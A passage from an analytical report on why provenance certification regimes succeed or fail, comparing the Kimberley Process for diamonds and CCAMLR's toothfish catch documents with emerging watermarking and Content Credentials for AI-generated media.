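# Why provenance certification regimes succeed or collapse, and what that means for labelling AI content

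## How provenance certification works and how it is judged

Provenance is a thing's origin and handling history: who made it, where, and who has altered or moved it since. A provenance certification regime is a set of rules that several independent parties share for recording this history, so that strangers can later rely on the record. Provenance does not establish whether what the thing shows or claims is true. A photograph of a staged scene, for example, can still have a complete and accurate provenance.

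Such regimes exist for rough diamonds, fish, grain, websites and phone calls, and AI companies are now building one for images, sound, video and text. Someone who sees a picture in a social media feed may want to know whether AI made it. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* invites people to upload the picture and ask "Is this AI-generated?", and the app then looks for SynthID, a watermark shared by several AI companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened a public checking page in May 2026. The big platforms also label AI content, though Instagram head Adam Mosseri expects them to get worse at spotting it as AI improves, according to Engadget's *Instagram chief*. A legal duty to mark AI-generated content took effect in the European Union on 2 August 2026, and by then about 190 organisations had signed a code of practice for meeting it (European Commission,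 2026). Rijo's *AI disclosure label* (2026) reports that India, China and New York also now require labels on some advertisements.

OpenAI's verification page recognised only OpenAI's own output when it opened. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the page gives no verdict when it finds no mark, because someone may have removed it.

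### Why people depend on a record

Buyers cannot judge a product's origin by using it, the way they can judge a restaurant by eating there. Fish from an illegal catch tastes the same as fish from a legal one, and organic wheat looks like any other wheat. Economists call such products credence goods. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of the subject, gives two reasons why a certifier can judge quality better than the buyer. The certifier may know more about the product, and it can pool the experience of many buyers.

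AI-generated images are much harder to spot than they were when early generators botched hands and lettering. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted pictures into real and AI-generated, 20 at a time. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pavão deliberately picked difficult cases, so that figure is probably near the low end of human accuracy. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports 69% accuracy on everyday scenes and 60% on unusual ones. Its participants mistook about 42% of the everyday AI images for real photographs.

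The best result for human viewers comes from young adults, who judged portraits correctly about 85% of the time in data that *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) analyses. Those portraits came from two generators that are no longer new. Even at that accuracy, most accusations would be false if one picture in ten in a feed were AI-made. Out of 1,000 pictures, a viewer would catch 85 of the 100 AI images and wrongly accuse about 129 of the 900 real ones. People taking a test also know that there are fakes to find. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) notes that earlier experiments mostly relied on explicit tasks of this kind, and finds that accuracy often falls towards chance as generators improve.

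So the viewer, like the fish buyer, needs somebody else's record.

### One item in five steps

A crate of fish can illustrate how a regime handles an item. The *Voluntary Guidelines for Catch Documentation Schemes* (2017), which the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) drew up for governments, describe most of the steps.

1. Issue. A government authority validates a certificate for the catch, with a unique number and details of the vessel, the species, the catch area and the landing. Whoever attaches the certificate, signature or mark is the issuer.
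2. Transfer. The certificate travels with the crate from exporter to carrier to processor to importer. If a processor splits the consignment or turns it into fillets, the new papers have to link back to the original certificate.
3. Verification. A verifier checks whether the record is true. Under the FAO model the importing state can ask the authority that validated the certificate to check it. Other regimes use private auditors or inspectors.
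4. Gatekeeping. Customs officers at the port of import accept the crate or refuse it. A gatekeeper is any party that goods or messages must pass through and that can turn away, or at least flag, those without a valid record.
5. Penalty. Somebody who cheated loses something: the trader a cargo or a licence, the auditor the right to audit. The FAO guidelines set no penalties themselves. They ask each validating state to confirm that it can enforce its own fishing laws.

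A record can stop matching the goods it describes when they change hands, and regimes differ in how closely they link the two. *Visible Value Chains* (Formenti, Henshilwood and Sugathan, 2026), a study for the UN's trade and development body, distinguishes traceability, which records a product's journey, from chain of custody, which verifies that the material is still the same. It lists four models of chain of custody. The strictest, identity preservation, keeps goods from one source separate from all others throughout the supply chain. Segregation lets certified goods from different sources mix with each other, but not with uncertified goods. Mass balance lets certified and uncertified goods mix, as long as nobody sells more certified goods than went in. Book-and-claim removes the physical link, so certificates trade separately from the goods.

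### Attaching a record to a file

A media file has no crate to staple a paper to. Engineers have three main tools instead.

Metadata is information stored inside the file next to the picture or sound, such as the date and the camera model. It can hold a lot of detail, but ordinary software can edit or delete it, and a screenshot doesn't keep it because it creates a new file.

Content Credentials, the signed records attached to media files, rely on digital signatures, which make a record hard to fake. The signer, say a camera maker or an AI company, keeps one key (a very large number) secret and publishes a matching key. Software reduces the file to a short code, called a hash, that changes if even one pixel does. The secret key turns that hash into a signature. Anyone with the published key can then confirm that this signer signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Forging a signature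 without the secret key would take an infeasible amount of computing (*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, 2026). But a signature does not stop a signer from lying, and because it usually sits in the metadata, deleting the metadata removes it too.

A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself: tiny changes to pixels or sound, or a slight statistical tilt in the choice of words. People do not notice it, and matching software detects it. It tends to survive a screenshot, because the screenshot copies the pixels, though it carries far less information than metadata can. (A visible logo in the corner of a picture is also called a watermark, and does a different job: it informs a human viewer and is no use as a machine-readable mark.)

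With these tools, an AI image can go through the same five steps as the fish. The company that runs the generator issues the record by signing the file, watermarking it or both. Transfer happens whenever someone uploads, resizes or forwards the file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip Content Credentials. For verification, software can instantly check whether a signature is valid, but it takes some kind of inspector to find out whether the signer described the file honestly. A social platform or browser can choose to act as gatekeeper by reading the record and showing a label. Penalties depend on regulators and on whoever keeps the list of signers that the checking software trusts.

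### Four questions to ask of any regime

Coverage is the share of all relevant items that enter the regime. Economic theory once predicted nearly full coverage, through what Dranove and Jin call the unraveling result. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best seller will do so. Buyers then think less of everyone who stayed silent, so the second-best seller has a reason to disclose too, and so on until only the worst seller is silent and buyers can infer its quality. The theory needs several strong assumptions, among them that proof is free and that buyers notice a missing label and become sceptical, which they often don't. In Dranove and Jin's example, restaurants usually kept their hygiene reports to themselves until regulation compelled them to publish. The reasoning hardly applies to images, since most honest photographs carry no signed record either.

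People get round certification by laundering, which means getting a clean record for an item that does not deserve one, or removing a record its holder does not want. Laundering seldom requires forgery. A bribed official can issue a genuine certificate for an illegal catch. A trader can use one genuine certificate for two crates. Someone with a camera that signs its pictures can photograph a screen showing an AI image, and the signature will be valid.

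The best evidence on what verifiers gain or lose by being honest comes from outside provenance certification. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay private auditors to report on their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of these audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit. The price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them. On paper, the penalties were severe and included loss of the auditor's licence.

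The researchers then ran an experiment with 473 factories. For a random half of them, auditors were randomly assigned and received a fixed fee from a central fund, independent inspectors re-measured a sample of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. False reports of compliance became 80% less likely. The factories also cut their pollution, which matters most because it means they had been relying on the false reports.

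The last question is how a regime treats non-participants, the countries, companies or people who make or handle the items but have not joined. It can refuse their goods, admit them with a warning, or treat them like everyone else's. FAO says that catch schemes work best when all the states involved cooperate, but that cooperation is hard to get. A regime that treats outsiders leniently lets cheats avoid its rules by not joining. One that shuts outsiders out can punish people who are too poor to comply. Formenti and colleagues describe producers in developing countries who lack the necessary technology, money and skills, and who face different requirements from each buyer. For AI images, the difficult non-participants are people running open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter.

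### Labels people want and labels they want to lose

A favourable label, such as "organic", raises an item's value, so holders want to keep it and cheats try to obtain it for goods that do not qualify. The regime therefore has to prevent cheating when it issues labels, and honest holders will help by looking after their own records. An unfavourable label lowers an item's value or credibility, so some holders try to remove it, and the mark has to survive attack by the person holding the file.

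A "Made with AI" label often lowers people's opinion of the content. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, and another in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower when the caption credited AI. However, *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and Yang that found no significant effect of the label. Context also seems to matter. In a study of Airbnb host profiles described in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), an AI attribution lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing, which is what social media feeds contain.

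Creators are more tempted to hide their use of AI when a label greatly lowers the value viewers place on their work. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models viewers who value an image of quality *v* at only *fv* once they learn that AI made it, where *f* lies between 0 and 1. If a platform exposes a creator who kept quiet, viewers discount the image further by a factor *k*, to *kfv*. If we add a probability *p* that the platform catches a silent creator, and assume that creators care about how viewers value their work, then creators gain by keeping quiet when (1 − *p*)*v* + *pkfv* is greater than *fv*, which simplifies to *p* < (1 − *f*)/(1 − *kf*).

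If *k* = 0.5 and viewers barely mind AI (*f* = 0.9), the platform needs to catch only about 18% of the creators who stay silent to make honesty the better choice. If *f* = 0.6, it needs to catch about 57%. For a fraudster with a fake photograph of a kidnapped relative, a label would make the image useless, so *f* is 0 and the platform would have to catch everyone. Viewers' disapproval cannot deter that person, but the threat of prosecution might.

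The people whose images do the most harm mostly want the AI label removed, but the label suits some people. An artist demonstrating a new generator will happily keep it, and a politician caught on genuine video would like the footage to be labelled as AI.

"Captured by this camera" is a favourable label. Leica began selling a camera that signs its pictures in October 2023. Engadget reports that Mosseri recommends "fingerprinting real media, not just chasing fake". *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that provenance can raise confidence in content that carries it even if nobody can label everything else.

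Each older regime is therefore a guide to only part of the AI problem. Certificates for diamonds, legally caught fish, organic grain and websites are records that the holder wants, so they are relevant mainly to signed photographs and newsroom footage. The same is mostly true of caller ID signing, since callers want people to pick up. Hidden marks in music and on banknotes hinder the person making the copy, so they are the closer precedent for "made with AI" labels.

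### Choosing the cases

These regimes make useful comparisons because each requires strangers to rely on a record that somebody else made, and each has run long enough for people to try cheating it. They also differ on questions that are still unsettled for AI labelling. Customs offices enforce some of them and browsers or phone companies enforce others, and their authority comes from treaties or statutes in some cases and from the decisions of a few firms in others.

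The sample is small, though, and it leans towards regimes that left a paper trail, which are the famous ones. Regimes also differ in many ways. If one with strong gatekeepers did well and one with weak gatekeepers did badly, the reason may be the gatekeepers, the price of the goods or the number of countries involved. A handful of cases can suggest causes but not prove them. Even Duflo and colleagues, who had hundreds of factories and random assignment, could not use their experiment to separate the effects of their four changes to the audit system, because they introduced them together. They also warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

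## Rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process

In the 1990s, rebel armies in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars partly by selling rough diamonds. The United Nations banned the trade, but the rebels' diamonds looked like any others. The Council of the European Union conceded in *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002) that the UN sanctions had neither stopped the flow nor ended the wars. Campaign groups, chiefly Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada (later renamed IMPACT), investigated how the diamonds were linked to the fighting and demanded tighter rules. Diamond companies also wanted a remedy because they feared a consumer boycott (Beevor, *A Blunt Tool for a Delicate Task*, 2024).

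In July 2000 the UN Security Council required a certificate of origin for Sierra Leone's legal diamond exports. According to the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, the government soon produced a tamper-resistant form with a slip on which the importing country confirmed the weight and value. In the same year, diamond-producing and trading states met in Kimberley, South Africa, and began developing a certification system for the whole trade. The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme started on 1 January 2003.

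### How a parcel crosses a border

To send a parcel of rough diamonds from Angola to a dealer in Antwerp, the exporter submits it to an Angolan government office, which validates a numbered certificate for it. The stones travel in a sealed container that shows any tampering. EU law forbids their import into Belgium unless the certificate is valid and clearly identifies the consignment, and the seals are unbroken. Officials open either every container or a selection based on risk. They detain a parcel that fails the checks and confirm receipt of one that passes.

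These checks establish that the parcel arrived as it left, but not who dug up the stones. The Belgian officials depend on Angola's controls over its mines and dealers for that. The scheme's founding text, the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), leaves these controls largely to each government. For instance, it only recommends licensing miners and dealers.

The same text commits members to publishing trade statistics every quarter and production statistics every six months, so a country that exports far more than it mines should attract questions. Members can send review missions to one another. They decide everything by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

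### The ban on trade with outsiders

Members promise not to trade rough diamonds with non-members. A rough stone is of little use until it is cut and polished, and more than 90% of that work happens in India. India imported about 106 million carats of rough diamonds in 2025, worth about $11 billion, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). Staying out therefore deprives a mining country of legal buyers and a cutting country of legal suppliers.

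The ban had this force from the start because the governments that negotiated the scheme already handled practically all the international trade. If they had handled only a tenth of it, countries outside the scheme would have traded with one another instead. Fishing regimes also use market access to put pressure on outsiders. IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the scheme had 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the EU counting as one participant.

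Governments also risked little by joining, because the consensus rule let each of them veto any finding against it. Beevor notes that supporters of the rule argued it would maximise membership.

### What the certificate leaves out

The Kimberley Process defines a conflict diamond as a rough diamond that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflict aimed at undermining legitimate governments. The definition doesn't cover governments' own use of diamond revenue, whatever the purpose, or polished stones. EU law treats a diamond as rough while it is unworked or "simply sawn, cleaved or bruted" (bruting grinds a stone into a round outline). A diamond that has been worked further doesn't need a certificate.

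The oddity of this definition became clear within months in the Central African Republic, where miners dig diamonds by hand from river deposits. In 2003 François Bozizé's rebels, who had been exploiting diamonds, captured the capital, and Bozizé became president. The scheme's members suspended the country for two months and then readmitted it. Because Bozizé no longer led a rebel movement, the country's diamonds no longer counted as conflict diamonds.

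In November 2008 Zimbabwe's army seized the Marange diamond fields in an operation that killed at least 107 people, according to a Human Rights Watch count that Beevor cites. The army then used forced labour, including child labour, in the mines. Because the perpetrators worked for the state, the diamonds went abroad with lawful certificates. Kimberley Process members agreed a reform plan with Zimbabwe in 2009, but the army kept control of the fields. In November 2011 members accepted a new deal that let the exports continue. Global Witness, a founding partner of the scheme, left in protest the next month. It also objected that the deal removed the official status of the Zimbabwean monitors at Marange.

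### Two ways to launder a stone

A smuggler who wants genuine paperwork for an ineligible stone usually carries it into a neighbouring member state and passes it off as local. If that state's government certifies the stone, through carelessness or for a bribe, the seal is intact, the form is authentic and only the origin is false. Stones from the Central African Republic typically go to Cameroon. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Conflict Diamonds from CAR Entering International Markets via Cameroon* summarises a 2016 investigation in which Partnership Africa Canada blamed Cameroon's failure to apply the scheme's rules.

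Investigators rarely manage to prove a case. Belgian authorities in Antwerp once seized stones that had come through Dubai and whose certificate gave the Democratic Republic of the Congo as their origin. Investigators believed that associates of Badica, a Central African buying house, had bought them in rebel-held areas. The UN sanctioned Badica and its Belgian sister company in August 2015. Former members of the UN's expert panel told Beevor that other companies had done the same, but that the proof was strong enough only in this case.

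The other method relies on sorting in a trading centre such as Dubai. A Kimberley certificate covers only one transaction, so a dealer who buys Central African stones there need not pass their certificate on. Because jewellers want stones of a particular type, dealers sort parcels by type and combine stones from several countries. The new parcel gets a certificate marked "mixed origin". Trading centres can issue any number of these certificates and need not name the countries, according to *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer*, an analysis by the International Peace Information Service (IPIS), a Belgian research institute, and several campaign groups. A smuggled stone mixed into the parcel is then certified with the rest. Re-sorting loses the record of a diamond's origin, much as taking a screenshot of a signed photograph loses the record attached to it.

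On paper, the Kimberley Process is a segregation scheme, and under EU law officials may certify stones for re-export only with conclusive evidence that they entered legally. But if the exporter belongs to an approved trade body, officials may accept the exporter's own signed declaration as that evidence.

A launderer who would rather avoid certificates altogether can have the stone polished.

### The Central African Republic embargo, 2013 to 2024

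In March 2013 a rebel coalition called Séléka overthrew President Bozizé of the Central African Republic, and Séléka commanders moved into the gold and diamond trade. Kimberley Process members suspended the country in May. From 2016 they allowed exports from government-controlled parts of the south-west, eventually eight districts, and in November 2024 they lifted the remaining restrictions.

Legal diamond exports from the Central African Republic fell from 365,917 carats in 2012 to 10,653 in 2016, and had recovered to only 118,044 by 2022, about a third of the 2012 level (Beevor). Mining fell much less. *Illicit diamond flows from the Central African Republic* (Verbruggen, 2021) estimated smuggling by subtracting the government's reported exports from the number of carats mined, which was itself estimated from satellite images, field surveys and historical records.

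| Period | Estimated production, carats a year | Legal exports, carats a year | Share smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight years before the embargo | 400,000–500,000 | 350,000–420,000 | about 20% |
| 2016–2018 | 359,000 | 30,000 | about 92% |
| 2019–2020 | 200,000 | 35,000 | about 83% |

The yearly figures add up to about 1.3 million smuggled carats over five years. Verbruggen gives the total as 1.217 million, which looks like an addition error. At $150 to $200 a carat, Verbruggen's total is worth $183 million to $243 million.

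Production estimates for 2017 range from 267,000 to 451,000 carats, and a field survey in 2019 suggested only 187,000 a year. Even at the lowest estimate, about four-fifths of the stones were outside the legal trade. The pre-embargo figure is also uncertain, because the World Bank estimated smuggling in those years at 25% to 40%.

Many of the smuggled stones came from the permitted south-west and were not conflict diamonds. Sellers there had other reasons to avoid the legal route. Until 2019, parcels could wait one to three months in the capital for inspection, which left the buying houses short of cash. A former UN expert told Beevor that most illicit sellers take 10% to 20% of their stones to the official export office and sell the rest over the border.

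To speed up exports, members agreed in 2019 that traders could ship stones first and monitors would then judge from photographs whether their sizes, colours and clarity matched those of diamonds from the south-west. A civil society expert who worked on the monitoring team told Beevor that the pictures were often too poor to judge and arrived months late, after dealers had dispersed the stones. Smugglers may also have learned what a south-western parcel should look like and assembled theirs to match.

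The embargo was only one cause of the collapse. The war drove out many of the traders who had lent miners money to dig, and the pandemic cut demand. But IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, which draws on interviews with miners, traders and officials, found that the embargo often harmed miners more than armed groups. Diamond prices fell and many miners switched to gold, which was not embargoed and increasingly funded the conflict.

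The Central African Republic and Cameroon both belonged to the Kimberley Process throughout. Its ban on trade with non-members had led countries to join, but most of the stones still bypassed the scheme.

### Governments that certify themselves

A government in the Kimberley Process both issues and verifies certificates, and it earns revenue from the exports it certifies. The polluting factories in Gujarat, by contrast, had to hire outside auditors. A government that admits to rebels at its mines faces suspension, the scheme's only real penalty, which also hurts honest miners. This gave President Bozizé of the Central African Republic a reason to keep denying that his country had a conflict diamond problem, even while new armed groups were profiting from mines in the north-east. The country's exports went on without restriction.

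Other governments can send a review mission to look into such a denial only if the government that made it consents, and members post the mission's report on a restricted part of the scheme's website. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, made up of campaign groups that observe the scheme, complained in *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a visit and that too many visits had become "tick-box" exercises. Some countries also file no annual report, although most do. Members submitted 54 reports for 2025, according to IANS.

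Members can act on even a damning review only by consensus. The Coalition argues that any proposal to label a member's stones as conflict diamonds would now be vetoed. Members suspended the Central African Republic in 2013, but only after rebels had overthrown the government that would have objected. The veto can also keep a restriction in place, and Beevor reports that it helped to block a plan to open more Central African districts to export. In more than twenty years, members have recognised conflict diamonds in only two places, the Central African Republic and Côte d'Ivoire. IPIS and the campaign groups report that customs officers stopped only a handful of shipments from the two embargoed countries, while hundreds of thousands of carats got through.

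IMPACT left the Kimberley Process in December 2017. The title of its report, *False Consumer Confidence in Diamonds* (2017), suggests its complaint was that the certificate gave buyers more assurance than the scheme's controls justified.

### Russian diamonds and the fight over the definition

*Kimberley Process* (2025), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says Russia mines around a third of the world's diamonds and accuses it of using the proceeds to fund its war against Ukraine. Russia's diamonds still travel with conflict-free certificates because Russia is a member state and the scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that fund rebel movements.

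Members failed to agree on a wider definition of conflict diamonds in 2019, and the question was still open at their annual plenary in Dubai in November 2025. The proposal there would have added violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and other non-state groups. JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025) reports that the EU, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine rejected it because it did not cover violence by governments. Many African delegates replied that covering governments could violate their sovereignty. The chair counted 30 countries in favour, including every African one present, but a single refusal would have blocked the proposal.

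The two sides have since blamed each other, and neither account is complete. Hans Merket, a researcher at IPIS, told JCK that the EU would never have accepted a new definition in a scheme that certifies Russian diamonds as conflict-free. The Civil Society Coalition, which also wanted the definition to cover governments, said that vetoes had come from all sides.

The next plenary, in New Delhi, ended on 4 December 2026 with the definition unchanged. Ronnie VanderLinden, president of the World Diamond Council, had opened it by asking for "a decision on two words". According to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*, members could not even agree on whether to acknowledge concerns about Russia's diamonds, and the industry will ask Ghana, which takes the chair in 2027, to revive the talks. Members adopted four decisions, on the secretariat's funding, its 2027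 budget and the succession of chairs.

By then, Russia's opponents had acted outside the scheme. In December 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, promised to ban imports of Russian gem diamonds from January 2024 and to extend the ban in stages to Russian stones polished in other countries. Kimberley certificates are little help in enforcing the ban, because they do not accompany stones after polishing and a mixed-origin certificate need not name its sources. The leaders therefore also promised a system for tracing rough stones to their origin, but their governments later postponed parts of it.

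According to IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*, the sanctions on Russian diamonds have led to significant advances in tracing, but there is now a new way around them. Russia could send stones to the Central African Republic and export them from there under genuine local certificates. A sudden rise in a country's exports would normally look suspicious, but people expect one after an embargo ends.

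### Has the share of conflict diamonds fallen?

The scheme's defenders can fairly point to its nearly universal membership and to official records for a trade that used to have hardly any. Verbruggen could estimate Central African smuggling only because the scheme requires governments to report their exports. The certificates also give customs officers legal grounds to seize a parcel.

Industry sources claim more, crediting the scheme with cutting conflict diamonds from 4% of legal sales to 1%, Beevor reports. South Africa's mining minister put the conflict-free share at 99% in SAnews' *Kimberly Process reforms to curb conflict diamond trade* (2013). More recently the scheme's chair, from the United Arab Emirates, put it at 99.8%, a claim that campaigners attack in Gems2Jewellery's *Civil Society Questions the “Breakthrough”*. Feriel Zerouki, then president of the World Diamond Council, argued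 in Jeweller's *Kimberley Process critics highlight structural flaws* that the scheme is the reason diamonds no longer fund wars in Angola and Sierra Leone. But both wars ended in 2002, before the first Kimberley certificate was issued. The scheme may have made it harder to fund a new war with diamonds, which is a benefit, though nobody can measure it.

The conflict-free percentages depend almost entirely on which stones count as conflict diamonds. Members have recognised conflict diamonds in two countries, both small producers. If every stone mined in the Central African Republic between 2016 and 2018 had counted, the total would have been about 359,000 carats a year, roughly 0.3% of what India alone imported in 2025. The conflict-free share would have stayed above 99% whether the embargo had worked perfectly or not at all.

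Since members lifted the embargo on the Central African Republic in November 2024, the Kimberley Process has recognised no conflict diamonds anywhere, although IPIS reported at the time that armed groups were still exploiting diamonds in the country's north-east. If the scheme's definition covered Russian diamonds, about a third of world production would count as conflict diamonds.

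## Catch documents for Patagonian toothfish

Toothfish are a better test of certification than diamonds because yearly estimates of the illegal catch exist from before and after the toothfish scheme began in 2000.

Patagonian toothfish, which American restaurants sell as Chilean sea bass, live in deep water around remote islands in the Southern Ocean. They can live for more than 50 years and mature late, so stocks recover slowly from overfishing. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), a treaty body that had 24 members in 2001, sets catch limits in most of these waters.

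### Poaching in the 1990s

Large-scale fishing for toothfish began in the early 1990s, after other stocks off Chile collapsed. *Patagonian Toothfish* (Lack and Sant, 2001), a study for the wildlife trade monitor TRAFFIC, describes how poachers moved on when governments began policing their waters. After Britain began policing the waters around South Georgia in 1994, the poachers went east to the Indian Ocean islands of South Africa, France and Australia.

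CCAMLR's *Report of the Working Group on Fish Stock Assessment* (2010) puts the illegal catch in its waters at 32,673 tonnes in 1996/97, the worst season, when licensed vessels reported about 10,400 tonnes. CCAMLR's estimates of illegal fishing also include vessels that broke no law because their country had not accepted its rules. Österblom and Bodin (2012), in *Global Cooperation among Diverse Organizations to Reduce Illegal Fishing*, value the peak illegal catch at more than $150 million.

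Poachers had little trouble landing their catch. An owner could register a vessel in a country such as Belize or Panama, which charged a fee and made few checks, and unload in Durban, Montevideo, Port Louis, Vigo or Walvis Bay. All of those ports except Port Louis, in Mauritius, were in CCAMLR member countries. But most of the fish ended up in a few rich markets. Japan, the United States, Canada and the EU imported nearly 30,000 tonnes of toothfish products in 2000, and more than half of it went to Japan.

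CCAMLR therefore decided to make illegal fish harder to sell. Its Catch Documentation Scheme, which covers Patagonian toothfish and the closely related Antarctic toothfish, became binding on members on 7 May 2000.

### Who signs for a catch

Suppose a vessel registered in Chile catches toothfish in the Southern Ocean and lands them in Uruguay. The buyer sends them to China for filleting and then to the United States. The current rules, in CCAMLR's *Catch Documentation Scheme for Dissostichus spp* (2022), require signatures along the whole route.

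The captain completes a catch document giving the vessel, its licence, the fishing dates, the area and the estimated weight, and certifies that any fish from CCAMLR's waters were caught according to its rules. Chile, as the flag state (the country where the vessel is registered), checks the licence and compares the reported area with the vessel's satellite track. If satisfied, Chile adds a confirmation number.

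An official in Montevideo certifies the landing, and the catch document records the verified weight. The exporter then signs an export document, which a Uruguayan official validates. When the fillets leave China, the exporter there signs a re-export document, which a Chinese official validates. The export and re-export documents both carry the number of the original catch document, whereas a diamond certificate covers only one transaction.

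American officials must check that the documents account for all the fish in the shipment and match CCAMLR's database, though they sign nothing. They can also open the containers. If they have doubts, they can ask Chile and Uruguay to help resolve them. They must refuse the fish if any of the information proves invalid.

Several governments therefore handle each record, but they can't all check the same things. A port official can weigh the fish but can't tell where the vessel caught them, so the recorded catch location depends mostly on the flag state. The first version of the scheme didn't specify how governments should verify a document. Lack and Sant called this a serious deficiency and urged governments to insist on satellite evidence.

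### States outside the commission

Unlike the Kimberley Process, which shuts out non-members, CCAMLR lets countries take part in its scheme without joining the commission. By 2001 it had invited 18 non-members, including China, Mauritius, Singapore and Belize. An outside country applies in writing and commits to the same rules as members, and CCAMLR reviews its status every year. A country that only trades in toothfish can apply for limited access, which lets it check import documents and issue re-export documents. In return, it must close its ports to toothfish that have not already come ashore in a participating country.

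Treating countries equally also makes the scheme easier to defend under world trade law, which restricts discrimination between them. FAO's *Trade related measures to combat unregulated fishing* reports that the World Trade Organization's secretariat cited the scheme as an example of an appropriate trade measure.

Outsiders had a commercial reason to accept the offer. Japan, the United States, the EU, China and Canada made up about 90% of the market, according to FAO, and all but Canada had joined the scheme by late 2003. Members must refuse undocumented toothfish, so a port that handled it risked losing its customers. After the scheme began, Port Louis, in Mauritius, remained the main landing place for illegal catches. Mauritius reported that 9,109 tonnes had passed through the port between January and October 2000, and announced that November that it would implement the scheme. China was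 also taking part by July 2001. The EU, itself a member, adopted the necessary regulation more than a year late.

In 2007 the United States, which by then received nearly half of all documented toothfish exports, used its buying power to go further than CCAMLR. It required imports to have electronic documents and satellite monitoring through CCAMLR's central system, but exempted the small-boat fleets of Peru and Chile from the monitoring. Lack (2008), in *Continuing CCAMLR's Fight against IUU Fishing for Toothfish*, credits this demand with persuading most countries to have their vessels report directly to CCAMLR in real time. CCAMLR's own rules let many of them wait until ten working days after the vessel had left its waters.

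### Illegal catch before and after 2000

CCAMLR's *Estimation of IUU catches of toothfish inside the Convention Area* (2010) describes how its secretariat estimates illegal catches. The secretariat multiplies the number of days illegal vessels spent fishing, estimated mostly from sightings, by the daily catch of licensed vessels in the same area. In 2009/10, for example, it estimated 350 vessel-days in one sector at 2.6 tonnes a day, or 910 tonnes. A vessel that nobody reports usually adds nothing to the total.

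The table groups the estimates by area, in tonnes.

| Season | Crozet and Prince Edward Islands | Kerguelen, Heard and McDonald Islands | Elsewhere or unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995/96 | 12,833 | 3,833 | 0 | 16,666 |
| 1996/97 | 19,087 | 13,211 | 375 | 32,673 |
| 1997/98 | 2,356 | 11,306 | 2,069 | 15,731 |
| 1998/99 | 2,018 | 1,664 | 3,061 | 6,743 |
| 1999/00 (scheme begins) | 1,621 | 3,754 | 2,269 | 7,644 |
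| 2000/01 | 805 | 6,554 | 1,443 | 8,802 |
| 2001/02 | 798 | 9,789 | 1,270 | 11,857 |
| 2002/03 | 422 | 6,792 | 208 | 7,422 |
| 2003/04 | 428 | 1,067 | 683 | 2,178 |
| 2004/05 | 72 | 533 | 1,978 | 2,583 |
| 2005/06 | 55 | 218 | 3,147 | 3,420 |
| 2006/07 | 0 | 451 | 4,249 | 4,700 |
| 2007/08 | 224 | 720 | 768 | 1,712 |
| 2008/09 | 0 | 0 | 938 | 938 |
| 2009/10 | 0 | 22 | 1,593 | 1,615 |

The illegal catch in 2009/10 was 95% below the peak. But most of the fall happened before the scheme existed, and the catch then rose for three seasons in a row.

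TRAFFIC estimated the illegal catch by subtracting reported landings from the toothfish in countries' import and export statistics and treating the surplus as illegal. Its estimate for 1999/00 was at least 21,500 tonnes, while CCAMLR's was about 8,500. For 2003 to 2007, TRAFFIC's estimates were between 1,380 and 8,682 tonnes a year. By this measure, the illegal catch fell sharply after the scheme began.

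Neither method is reliable. Sightings miss some vessels, and Lack and Sant note that transfers between ships at sea were making illegal catches harder to estimate. Trade statistics miss both toothfish sold under other names and legal fish eaten in the country that caught it. The two estimates cover different areas, since the trade figures include fish from outside CCAMLR's waters.

### Documents, patrols and depleted stocks

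Two-thirds of the fall between 1996/97 and 1998/99 took place around the Crozet and Prince Edward Islands, where poachers had largely fished out the stocks. Only 25% to 30% of the original stock remained around Crozet, and catches around the Prince Edward Islands had dropped to about a tenth of their initial level.

Patrols probably explain much of the rest. According to CCAMLR's *Elimination of IUU fishing and the world's first catch document scheme*, France and Australia arrested 18 vessels between 1997 and 1999 around Kerguelen, Crozet, and the Heard and McDonald Islands. Members also tightened control over their own fleets, for example by requiring satellite tracking. CCAMLR estimated at the time that members' vessels illegally caught 37,270 tonnes in 1996/97 and none in 1999/00, although some owners may simply have changed flags.

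The second fall, after 2001/02, is stronger evidence that the documents worked. According to Lack, the scheme became fully operational only in May 2002, and within two seasons the illegal catch fell by 82%. However, CCAMLR strengthened port inspections and its vessel blacklist at about the same time, and patrols continued. In 2003 several members together chased one poaching vessel, the Viarsa 1, for 7,200 km.

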